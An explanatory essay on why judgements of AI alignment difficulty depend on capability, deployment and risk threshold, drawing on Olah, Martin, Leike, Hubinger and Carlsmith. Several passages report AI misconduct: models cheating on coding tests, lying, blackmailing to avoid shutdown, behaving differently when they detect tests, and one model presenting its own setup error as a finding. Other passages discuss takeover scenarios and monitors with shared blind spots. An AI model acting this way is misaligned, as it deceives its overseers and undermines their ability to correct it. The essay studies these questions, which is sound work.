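# How hard is AI alignment? Why the answer depends on which systems, which use and how much risk

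## What does the question "how hard is alignment?" leave unsaid?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend. Developers of today's systems train a large network on text and other data, then adjust it with feedback until its behaviour looks right, rather than programming that behaviour line by line. The result may differ from what they intended. A customer-service assistant, for example, is aligned if it refunds the right customers, but misaligned if training that rewarded closed complaints has taught it to tell customers a refund is on its way when it isn't.

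Besides refunds, researchers worry about AI that forms ambitious goals of its own and deceives people to reach them. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes the field's aim as AI that behaves as intended instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses chess to explain why this might be difficult in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. If AI systems become much more able than the people checking them, those people will be in the novice's position.

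Informed people have given answers ranging from "very easy" to "impossible" when asked how hard alignment is. They have real differences of opinion about AI, but they may also mean different things by "hard".

### What "hard" is relative to

"Hard" is always relative to a task, to someone doing it and to a standard of success, and in ordinary conversation the context usually makes all three clear. A strong swimmer may call a river easy to cross and a parent carrying a toddler may call it hard, and both are right, because they differ in who is crossing and what the crossing involves. The standard of success matters too, since a person who only wants to get across once has a much easier job than a ferry company that must carry ten thousand passengers a year without any of them drowning.

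Christopher Kennedy's *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007) gives an account of how words like "hard" work. Kennedy studies gradable adjectives, which apply to things in degrees, and finds that even their plain form involves a comparison. "The river is wide" is true when the river's width reaches some standard. The meaning of a *relative* adjective such as "wide" or "expensive" doesn't set that standard, so speakers take it from the context. *Absolute* adjectives such as "full" and "wet" have scales with an endpoint, which provides the standard. A full glass is at the top of its scale, and a wet towel is anywhere above the bottom. Kennedy explains the difference by a rule of economy, under which listeners use the conventional meaning of the words as far as they can and turn to context only when that isn't enough. "Hard" is a relative adjective, because a scale of difficulty has no natural point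 where hard begins. A person who hears "alignment is hard" with no standard attached therefore has to supply one, probably without noticing.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes something difficult. Gwen Bradford, in the book *Achievement*, measures difficulty by how much intense effort an activity takes. Hasko von Kriegstein, in *On Being Difficult*, objects that this account is incomplete and ties one kind of difficulty to a low probability of success. Effort and the probability of success can vary separately. Hauling a raft over a wide, slow river may take a day of exhausting work and almost never fail, while a leap across a narrow gorge takes a second and often kills. Both ideas appear in arguments about AI, and both fit if we define the difficulty of alignment as the work, skill or luck needed to reach a stated standard of alignment.

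### The choices that fix the question

*Capability level* means how able the system is, from below human to human-level to superhuman. The label only makes sense for specified tasks, because a chess program can beat every grandmaster and still be unable to book a train. A human-level system is about as able as a skilled person at the specified tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task.

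*Deployment setting* means where and how people use the system: the tasks they give it, what it can access, how far it acts on its own, how many copies run, and how careful the people running it are. The same model might answer questions in a chat window and also pay a firm's invoices unattended, where a mistake moves money. The setting can also change how a model behaves. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. If a model can do this, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

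*Residual risk* is the chance of a stated harm that remains after all safety work, over a stated period. A complete estimate would be, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a bank's AI agent sends a customer's savings to a stranger within a year. Real estimates can be less complete. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay from around the turn of 2026, puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10% even if alignment is easy and its techniques carry over to superintelligence, but gives no period for that estimate.

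The *risk threshold* is the highest residual risk at which a person or organization still considers a system aligned enough. The essay's author calls that 10% "ludicrously high", so their threshold is lower. A bank might set its own at one misdirected payment in a million. Thresholds can be far apart, as one reader pointed out in a reply to the essay. The reader thought most people who work on alignment would call the risk of relying on AI to solve alignment unacceptable, but a risk can be unacceptable without exceeding 50%.

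The word "aligned" is ambiguous without a stated threshold. Some people treat it as an absolute, like "full", so a system with any flaw fails the test. For others it is relative, like "wide", and a system passes if it does well enough for the purpose at hand. An engineer who says "we will never align these things" and one who says "we mostly have" may therefore be looking at the same error rate.

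A question about alignment difficulty is *indexed* if it specifies a capability level, a deployment setting and a risk threshold, which together make up its *index*. The two best-known scales of alignment difficulty are both useful, but neither specifies all three.

### Olah's chart

The idea behind the older scale appears in Anthropic's *Core views* statement of March 2023, which placed the difficulty of building advanced, broadly safe AI on a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divided the spectrum into scenarios. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated kind. In the intermediate scenarios, success is possible but takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody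 can control a system broadly more capable than its makers, and such systems should not be built.

Later that year Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, turned the spectrum into a chart. Its horizontal axis has five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo is the American programme that put people on the Moon. P versus NP is a question in theoretical computer science, unsolved when Olah drew the chart, about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Olah drew curves above the axis for different schools of opinion, so that a person's view can appear as a spread of probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the chart in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) to argue that an Apollo-sized problem is still quite possible.

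The chart specifies very little about which systems, which use or how much risk it covers. Discussions of it tend to assume superintelligence, but Anthropic's text refers only to "advanced AI systems", which could mean anything from a very good programmer to something beyond all human experts. Anthropic doesn't specify the deployment setting. The nearest thing to a risk threshold is the phrase "little risk to humans", which one reader will take to mean one in a million and another one in fifty.

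It is also unclear what the marks measure. In the discussion under *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, the author said they stood for total effort, so one could crudely relabel the axis in person-hours. One reader thought "steam engine" meant a world where today's training and testing methods, or others no harder to invent, keep working up to superintelligence. Another thought it meant a world where developers do not have to get everything right on the first try.

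The person-hours reading fits poorly at the right-hand end of the axis. P versus NP sits further along than Apollo, although Apollo employed hundreds of thousands of people and P versus NP has only ever occupied a small community of specialists. The order makes more sense on von Kriegstein's view of difficulty, because a rich country that spends enough can expect to reach the Moon, but no budget guarantees a proof. The axis probably measures effort on the left and the chance of success on the right, which is fine for a cartoon but makes it hard to compare two answers.

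The essay uses the history of the steam engine to argue that people could well die even in a steam-engine world. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but when Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, it had no brakes, because no earlier steam device had needed them. Cugnot allegedly drove it into a wall. An AI developer might likewise align one model, scale up, and meet a fault that a little tinkering would fix, but the new model might be capable enough to evade the tests and leave no time for tinkering. Or the developer might know exactly what to do but skip it for fear that a competitor would get ahead.

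A reader objected that a charitable reading of the chart already counts this sort of trouble as difficulty, which would make the essay's title misleading. The objection looks right for the fault that appears only after scaling up. If "steam engine" means that alignment takes little work, alignment can be that easy and still go fatally wrong. If it means that present methods keep working, a world where they fail at the last step doesn't count as a steam-engine world. The author and this reader could agree on the wording without changing their beliefs about AI. But a different reader doubted that the next model is likely to have serious new faults when the last few steps up produced none, and relabelling the axis won't settle that.

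### Martin's ten levels

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) builds on Olah's chart but drops the historical comparisons. Martin asks which technique would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution. Each level includes the techniques from the levels below it.

| Level | What would suffice |
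|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training; systems do the commonsense version of what people ask |
| 2 | RLHF, done diligently across a wide range of situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which AI-written feedback covers cases that human raters miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps people supervise work they could not check alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, with AI systems also researching better ways to oversee |
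| 6 | Oversight that adds interpretability, meaning tools for reading a system's internal processes |
| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory that predicts how systems will generalise, because experiments come too late or are too dangerous |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing; alignment is impossible in principle |

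Above level 3, Martin assumes that a system able to earn perfect marks from human raters has probably learned to model what the raters want to see rather than to do what they want. Above level 7, Martin also assumes a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in strategic awareness and general ability that makes earlier techniques obsolete. The scale is ordinal, so the steps need not be equal, and Martin suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. The scale covers only technical alignment, so misuse of a well-aligned system or commercial pressure to build systems that pursue crude targets does not raise the level. Someone worried about either could still easily answer "very hard" when asked how hard alignment is.

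Of the three choices, capability is the one Martin comes closest to fixing, by naming transformative AI, but that term still covers a range of systems. Martin thought it plausible that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, needed techniques between levels 2 and 3, and that a slightly better successor might need level 5. If one step between models can add two levels or more, difficulty could vary widely among transformative systems. Martin explicitly leaves the deployment setting open, saying that the aligned system might work in a research lab or in the world as a whole.

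Martin's definition of alignment difficulty contains an implicit risk threshold. Martin defines the difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to bring an AI system into line with "human values and expectations", a broader target than the intentions of its developers and users, and to do so "well enough" to mitigate the risks of unaligned AI. Martin gives no figure for the risk that may remain, but offers two readings of "well enough". On the stricter reading, a technique must keep working however intelligent the system becomes. On the looser reading, it need only align systems that can be trusted with work that lowers the overall danger from AI, which Martin later called high-impact tasks. Martin cites a version of the looser view from the alignment researcher Jan Leike and colleagues, who know of no technique that scales indefinitely and think it is enough to align a system that can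 automate alignment research.

Suppose a researcher believes that RLHF will safely align an AI able to do alignment research in a closed lab, but that aligning superintelligence will require a new theory of generalisation. This researcher should rate the difficulty of alignment at level 2 on the looser reading of the question and level 8 on the stricter one. These answers differ by more than half the scale, even though the researcher's beliefs are the same.

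The same thing can happen between two colleagues who share every estimate. Suppose both think that, with present methods, a human-level programming agent whose work people review has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing serious harm, and that the chance rises to one in fifty if firms run a million copies of it unsupervised. Both also think present methods offer no good odds of avoiding serious harm from superintelligence. (The numbers are invented.) The colleague who pictures the reviewed agent says that alignment is going fairly well, while the one who pictures superintelligence says that nobody knows how to do it. Even if both had pictured the million copies, they could have disagreed about whether one in fifty is tolerable. It is an open question how much of the actual disagreement about alignment is of this kind, though some of it plainly is not. The thesis to be tested is that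 two people can agree about every fact and still give different answers when the capability level, deployment setting and risk threshold are left unstated.

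## How does the answer change with the capability of the system?

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested that people who work on alignment confuse each other partly because they have systems of different ability in mind. Shlegeris distinguished three "regimes": systems that are less generally capable than people, systems that do all the important tasks about as well as people, and systems that are wildly superintelligent.

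People focus on different levels of capability partly because they expect different futures. If AI advances quickly from human level to far beyond it, safety methods have to work on arbitrarily capable systems almost from the start. If it advances more slowly, it may be enough to align systems slightly smarter than people and have them help with the rest. People also worry about different harms. Someone who fears that AI will end up controlling the future has reason to think about systems at human level and above. Others may fear a missed opportunity, in which developers can train AI to give persuasive answers but not honest ones, and so never get much useful advice from it. That could happen with roughly human-level systems that don't seek power.

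### Four properties that change with capability

Shlegeris listed four properties that change how hard alignment is as systems improve. Competence and self-understanding make it easier, while plans and concepts that people can't understand make it harder.

*Competence* matters because some failures happen only when a system is bad at its job. A weak refund assistant may pay the wrong customer because it misread the company's policy. A superintelligent one would understand the policy and could work out what the company would want in cases the policy doesn't cover. It would also recognize its own weaknesses, such as the kinds of input likely to fool it.

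However, a system can know what people want without wanting it too. Shlegeris at first included harmful side effects among the problems that competence solves. Another researcher, Alex Turner, objected that a system can know that people would consider an outcome a side effect and still cause it. Turner contrasted this with safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without causing damage. A system that recognizes its way of exploring is unsafe has its own reasons to find a better one. Shlegeris agreed and removed side effects from the list.

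*Self-understanding* helps because people can ask the system about itself. A very capable model could probably explain why it believes something, and could say whether any input would make it do something its makers wouldn't like. A roughly human-level model may not know. (Getting the capable model to answer honestly is a separate difficulty, and a serious one.)

*Inscrutable plans*, by contrast, make alignment harder as systems become more capable. A system might act to increase its own influence in ways its overseers don't recognise. Below human level, its plans may already be hard to follow, but it is too weak to gain power by stealth. This becomes something of a problem around human level and is clearly a problem well above it.

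*Inscrutable concepts* are ideas that a system reasons with but people cannot grasp. If a decision rests on such ideas, people could not spot-check even the best explanation they could follow. Developers could restrict the system to actions it can justify in human terms, but Shlegeris worried that it would then perform too badly to compete. One reader said hedge funds already face this choice. Rivals can copy any trading signal a person can understand, so the most reliably profitable signals are the ones people find hardest to interpret, and a fund that insists on understanding its trades earns less.

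If this is right, alignment may get easier as systems go from poor to fairly good, and harder after that. During the first stretch, a system stops making many of the mistakes that come from misunderstanding, while it is still too weak for hidden plans to matter much. The safety tax, meaning spending on safety as a share of spending on capability, could therefore fall before it rises. Someone who saw several years of improvement might reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to continue.

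The helpful half of the list is less certain than the other half. One reader pointed out that a system could become able to do something powerful before it became able to do it safely. Being better than humans at safety may not be enough at that point. People are vastly better than chimpanzees at AI safety and may still not be good enough. Another reader doubted that self-understanding comes with general ability. For example, a device might let one person in ancient Greece put questions to the whole of modern civilisation, which spends a tenth of its income on answering them. The device would be wildly superhuman to the Greek, but modern civilisation doesn't understand itself very well.

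### Is it the same problem at every level?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Shlegeris that the core of the problem stays the same at every level of capability. If a person asks a system for something and gets a result they didn't want, even though the system could have given them what they wanted, Wentworth would call that an alignment problem, whether the system is a superintelligence or Google Maps. Capability mainly changes how much damage the problem does.

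Wentworth also distinguished alignment from safety. Developers may make an AI safe by limiting it to situations close to its training data, but this makes it less useful. An advance in alignment would let them use a more capable AI at the same level of safety. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, agreed that the core problem is the same at every level of capability but added that the solutions can change. Another reader noted that, with a weak system, putting a person at a strategic point is often enough.

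This reply refutes the idea that people who study weak systems and people who worry about superintelligence are working on unrelated problems. If the problems share a core, researchers can learn something about future systems from a fault in a present-day chatbot. But the difficulty can still depend on capability. Finding the prime factors of a number, for example, is the same problem however long the number is, yet a child can factor 15, while banks protect their secrets on the assumption that nobody can factor certain 600-digit numbers. Wentworth and Shah both allow for a change in difficulty when they say that the stakes or the solutions vary, because higher stakes call for fewer faults and somebody has to find the new solutions.

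Wentworth's definition does change the shape of the curve. If a failure counts only when the system could have done better, the refund assistant that misread the policy was incompetent rather than misaligned. The failures that growing competence removes then weren't alignment failures, so much of the dip disappears. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), similarly uses "misalignment" only for cases where an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If an AI overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, the plan calls that a mistake. Both the misread policy and the overloaded line are alignment failures if alignment means reliably acting as intended. So two people who expect the same behaviour from the next model may disagree about whether alignment is getting easier,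 because only one of them counts mistakes like these.

### Two answers from one person

Individual researchers also give different answers for different systems. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic than ever, but much more so about present models than about superintelligence. Leike describes work on present models as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Aligning superintelligence, in Leike's view, is unsolved and may turn out to be extremely difficult. Leike therefore keeps to the nearer goal that Martin cited, an AI that can do alignment research as well as people can. It should be aligned well enough that people trust it to do the research more than they trust themselves.

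The optimism about present models rests mainly on automated audits. In these, one AI model tries to draw misbehaviour out of another in a given scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web or facing a shutdown it can prevent only by harming people. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike had been nervous early in 2025, when developers were using much more reinforcement learning and several of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception. In the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models of May. Opus 4.5 was better again in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with it. By then, fairly simple additions to the training data had reduced agentic misalignment, such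 as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests.

Leike considers the audits very imperfect, though the best measure available. Models could have scored better because they recognised that they were being tested. But when Anthropic's researchers removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the finished model was both less aware of them and less misaligned. This suggests that test awareness accounts for only a small part of the improvement, at least in Anthropic's models. Leike could not vouch for other companies' models.

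None of this is much evidence about superintelligence, because researchers can trust an audit only if they can read the transcripts and check the judge's verdicts. Once they can't follow what a model is doing, Leike expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Anthropic's team spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising hard judgement tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress.

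Leike thinks the automated researcher is more manageable because its overseers would be experts in its subject. They could read its work, and if people can work out how to align superintelligence, an AI as good as people can too. A reader of the essay raised a good objection. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, while a thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake, so an AI as good as any single alignment researcher could still be a poor replacement for the field. People also can't check the difficult judgements separately, because a model makes dozens of them during ordinary work, when it decides what to plot or which pattern to mention.

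The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that alignment is good enough to hand the work over to such a researcher. The graphs in Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) are "fake" because they sketch intuitions rather than data. More capable models have so far also been better aligned, but Barak thinks the improvement isn't enough to match the higher stakes that come with their new abilities. Barak expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, which AI can help with, and does not think people can safely wait for AI to solve the problem while companies put it to riskier uses. Leike and Barak could agree from the same audit scores that models have improved, yet disagree about whether alignment is improving faster than the stakes are rising.

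They also seem to differ about how far AI has already come. Barak thinks models are arguably past the level at which reliable, scalable human supervision can make them safe, but he is encouraged that alignment has kept improving anyway. (Models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use them to monitor each other.) Leike thinks people can still understand what models do. The two may disagree less than they appear to, since a person might be able to follow any one transcript but could not read ten million of them.

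### Why success may not carry upward

Evan Hubinger, who thought an Apollo-sized problem still quite possible on Olah's chart, is also pleased with current models. If he had to choose between the values Claude 3 Opus would hold after ideal reflection and those of a median human, he would find it a close call and probably pick Claude. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he worries about systems smarter than the people overseeing them. When a person can read a transcript and tell whether the model did something wrong, developers can find a fault, fix it and check again. With a smarter system, people can no longer reliably tell. Hubinger thinks developers haven't really met this problem yet.

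Hubinger thinks the failures researchers have seen so far were the easy kind. Models that only pretended to be aligned, or that resorted to blackmail, wrote out their bad reasons plainly, and researchers could provoke the behaviour with made-up scenarios. Hubinger expects this to change as models become more capable, because training favours whichever character a model can play successfully. A weak model can play a decent science fiction villain but is bad at imitating a real superintelligence, so training selects the fictional character. A stronger model can play a realistic superintelligence well, and if that character is misaligned, it will probably be much better at hiding its misalignment.

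Hubinger worries most about training systems for tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company, because this rewards them for gathering resources and power. At the start of 2024, Hubinger put the chance that such training would be catastrophic at 20–25%, and almost two years later thought developers had hardly begun it. Hubinger had also given a 5–10% chance to catastrophic misalignment arising just from training a model to predict text, but lowered this to 1–5% because developers had scaled up such training without seeing that misalignment.

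In September 2026, Hubinger told a colleague who had resigned from Anthropic that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%, as quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that the risk from present models was low. These statements are consistent because most of the 10% comes from a superintelligence that might result from AI improving itself.

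Hubinger's 10% depends both on how hard he thinks alignment is and on how soon he expects superintelligence. Someone who thinks alignment is just as hard, but expects no superintelligence before 2050, should give a lower figure for the next decade.

One reader of Hubinger's essay argued that nobody has to leap from present models to superintelligence, because each aligned model can help people align a successor that is only slightly smarter. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope, but objected that AI progress is exponential, so each step is bigger than the last. Another reader asked what units Hubinger was using. Suppose one model can complete tasks that take a person an hour, and its successors manage tasks of two, four and eight hours. The steps grow if they are measured in hours but stay the same size if they are measured in doublings. Hubinger pointed to growth in the length of tasks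 that models can do and in the revenue they earn. The reader preferred an index built from many benchmark scores, which had been rising in a straight line.

The argument depends on whether the older model can still catch the newer one's faults. That might get harder even if capability rises in equal steps, so neither graph can settle the matter. Planting faults in the newer model and counting how many the older one finds would be more informative.

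Google DeepMind's plan deals with the uncertainty by limiting its scope. Shah and colleagues consider "Exceptional AGI", which at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave novel risks from superintelligence for future work. They expect supervision to become harder as a system's lead over its overseer grows. But they also assume that general ability won't jump suddenly without a large increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort, so they can prepare for the next few steps and put off the rest. Reading this as a plan for superintelligence would greatly overstate the team's confidence. Leopold Aschenbrenner was more worried about the timing in *IIIc. Superalignment*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected descendants of current techniques to work mostly fine on human-level systems,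 but warned that vastly superhuman ones, which pose a fundamentally new problem, could follow in less than a year.

### "Human-level" is not one point

All these arguments place systems on a line from below human to above it, but the AI models of late 2026 don't fit on a line very well. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says it was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

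Less than a month earlier, the best AI models had failed at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave them tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work had it come from a person. The models were better at clearly defined jobs such as coding than at ones that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 could already draw an acceptable basic chart most of the time, so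 Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November, and they also fell short of the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's general index of capability, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on the staff tasks. Models with similar overall scores on the index can also differ between technical subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but lost to it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

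Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, advises readers to stop thinking about "human-level" AI altogether. It predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. Williams notes that the Riemann proof might mean that superintelligence is close, or that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

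Unevenness affects alignment as well as usefulness. An uneven system could combine the problems of two regimes, planning well enough to hide things from its overseers but understanding itself too poorly to answer their questions. It could also be easier to oversee at the tasks where it is strongest. For example, the Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no explanation in ordinary mathematical prose. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes how mathematicians find it almost unreadable. The trouble so far seems to be its length and format rather than concepts beyond human reach.

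People can still be sure that the proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed this within a day. They checked that the code proves exactly the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and they ran the proof through several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. So the reliable check that Hubinger fears losing can remain available at a superhuman level, provided that the task is proving a theorem. No comparable check exists for deciding whom to hire. People may therefore find it easier to oversee a brilliant mathematical AI than a mediocre AI manager, and ranking the two by general intelligence would not show this.

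Leike's nearer goal is less vague than "human-level" because it names a job, alignment research, but that job has very different parts. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all the code for Leike's field of research at Anthropic, and Leike thought that decisions requiring taste took up only a small fraction of researchers' time. Those decisions may matter out of proportion to the time they take. An AI that mistakes its own setup error for a discovery, as GPT-6 Astra did at Epoch, could do a lot of harm in a project to find out whether other AIs are safe.

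A question about alignment should therefore specify tasks or measurable abilities. "How hard is it to align human-level AI?" could refer to a system that proves famous theorems but botches simple experiments, or to one that can run a research project for a month without help. The most useful details to specify are those that make oversight easier or harder, such as whether the system can recognise a test and whether anyone can check its work.

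## How does the answer change with the way the system is used?

Two shops could use the same model to handle refunds. In the first, it drafts replies that an employee reads before sending. In the second, it pays refunds of any size overnight without anyone checking them. The model misreads the refund policy equally often in both, but in the first shop an employee spends a minute fixing the mistake, while the second shop loses money and may not notice for weeks.

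How serious a flaw is depends on how the system is deployed. An assistant can't leak bank details it can't see. The more it does without approval, the longer a mistake can continue before anyone notices. Running more copies creates more chances for a mistake, and some operators set safeguards such as spending limits while others don't. The tasks matter too. Some are more dangerous than others, and a model that behaves well when it can do what people ask may behave badly when the task turns out to be impossible.

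### Why the benefit belongs in the question

A system is easy to make safe if nobody needs it to do anything. For example, the shop's assistant can't pay the wrong customer if it is never switched on. A question about how hard alignment is therefore has to specify what people should get from the system, because otherwise leaving it off would count as a solution.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes the benefits of AI in his definition of solving alignment. He starts with two goals, which are to gain the main benefits of superintelligent AI and to prevent a bad takeover, in which AI systems seize power flagrantly against the intentions and interests of the people who make and use them.

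In Carlsmith's terms, people *avoid* the alignment problem if they prevent a bad takeover by not building superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and still prevent the takeover, even if they get nothing useful from them, for example by locking the AI in a secure box and never interacting with it. They *solve* it if they also gain the main benefits of superintelligence and get a significant part of those benefits from the dangerous agents. By this definition the world is currently avoiding the problem, but only as long as nobody builds a superintelligent agent.

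Carlsmith finds it plausible that people could avoid the alignment problem and still get many of the benefits of superintelligence by using large numbers of fast agents, each only somewhat smarter than a person, and thinks this would probably be safer. Carlsmith would also count the problem as solved if people kept superintelligences under control and got good work out of them, even if those systems didn't share human values. "The alignment problem" here is a larger task than making one system act as its developers and users intend.

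Carlsmith's standard is stricter than the minimal one associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, which requires only that an AI perform a single powerful feat with less than a 50% chance of killing everyone. But it is much looser than a standard Carlsmith sees in the background of many discussions, which requires an AI to which people could hand over the future for good. Nobody could ever correct such a system or shut it down, so its makers would have to foresee every way its values might go wrong as it improved itself. Carlsmith agrees that this sounds extremely difficult, but he suspects that people who have absorbed this picture sometimes judge every proposal against it and so find them all inadequate. Whether people can still correct a system is part of how it is deployed, so someone who thinks alignment is hopeless for an AI that nobody can switch off might think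 it manageable when people keep that ability.

Sammy Martin makes a similar point about *high-impact tasks*, which lower the overall danger from AI. Some would lower it only a little, others would be far more radical, and some would automate parts of alignment research. Martin asks what it takes to get an AI that can do such tasks and be trusted with them. Once developers have chosen a design, the training data and a task, there is a fact about whether the finished system will do the task as they want. Difficulty then becomes a more technical question of how large and complex the training data, including the feedback, must be.

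A reader objected that the tasks people need from AI depend less on alignment than on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Martin agreed that this might be the most important factor. If an engineered pandemic is much easier to start than to stop, a protective AI may have to do something drastic, and people would need to trust it with a lot of power. If defence is easy, it may be enough for AI to do many modest jobs. Two people who agree about machine learning could therefore disagree about how hard alignment is because they disagree about how hard it is to stop a pandemic.

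### When safety depends on what an AI wants

Carlsmith writes that AI systems may at some point be in a position to take over, with at least some chance of success. People would then be relying on them not to try, much as a bank relies on a clerk's honesty once the clerk has a key to the vault. Carlsmith calls this a "vulnerability-to-alignment condition". The refund assistant couldn't take over the world whatever it wanted, so people can rule that out without knowing what it wants.

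The debate about AI risk has often focused on one superintelligence that could take over alone and with extreme ease. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid that situation. By the time anyone can build an agent that could overpower today's world, the world might be much better defended. It is harder to prevent a situation in which several systems could collectively take over, because it may take one superintelligent agent to stop another, so people would depend on the motives of the agents doing the stopping. Those agents might cooperate against people, or each seize what they can without a common plan and leave people with nothing.

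What an AI does depends on its circumstances as well as its motives. An AI deciding whether to seize power would weigh what it might gain, and its chance of succeeding, against the best it could get by behaving. A mild desire for more computing power may do no harm in a system that would almost certainly fail and be worse off for trying, but it could be disastrous in one that was almost certain to succeed. Good security makes an attempt less likely to work and therefore less tempting.

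Carlsmith concludes that the standard an AI's motives have to meet changes with its surroundings. A laboratory might reasonably trust a model to do research on a sealed network, yet have evidence that is far too weak to trust the same model to run a power grid. For the same reason, a developer can't align a system once and treat the job as finished. The world around it may become easier to take over, for instance because governments and companies have handed more of their work to AI.

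### How small risks add up

Takeover is the extreme case. For ordinary mistakes, the number of decisions matters more than motives. Suppose each decision has a chance *p* of going wrong, independently of the others. Each decision then has a 1 − *p* chance of going right, and the chance that all *N* go right is (1 − *p*)^*N*. So the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table gives this chance when *p* is one in a million.

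| Number of decisions | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 5 million | 99% |

So a model that would almost certainly get through a small trial will almost certainly fail somewhere once a million people use it. By the same formula, a firm willing to accept a 1% chance of failure over a thousand decisions can use a model that fails once in 100,000. To keep the same 1% risk over a million decisions, it needs a model that fails once in 100 million.

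It is also harder to find out whether a model is that good. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 million decisions, testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure, in conditions that match real use.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue for AI. Copies of a model share the same flaws, whereas a thousand human clerks would misread the policy in different ways. If a situation causes one copy to fail, it will probably cause the others to fail too, and anyone who finds a trick that works on one can use it on all of them.

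Suppose a developer thinks there is a 99% chance that a model has no flaw and a 1% chance that it has one that ruins one decision in every 10,000. The average failure rate is still one in a million, so the expected number of failures over a million decisions is still one. But the chance of any failure is now only 1%, not 63%, and if failures do occur there will be about a hundred of them. A trial of a thousand decisions would hardly help to distinguish the two cases, because the chance of seeing a failure is about 0.1% in both. The difference may matter a great deal to someone running the model, since a hospital might cope with one wrong prescription a year more easily than with a hundred in a week.

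Shared flaws also weaken safety checks. If a model errs once in a thousand decisions and an independent checker misses one error in a thousand, only one error in a million decisions gets through. But if the checker is a copy of the model with the same blind spot, nearly all the errors may get through. The formula is no use for an AI that behaves well until it has a good chance of taking over, because people can learn very little from a billion harmless decisions about what it will do then.

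### Break-ins during security tests

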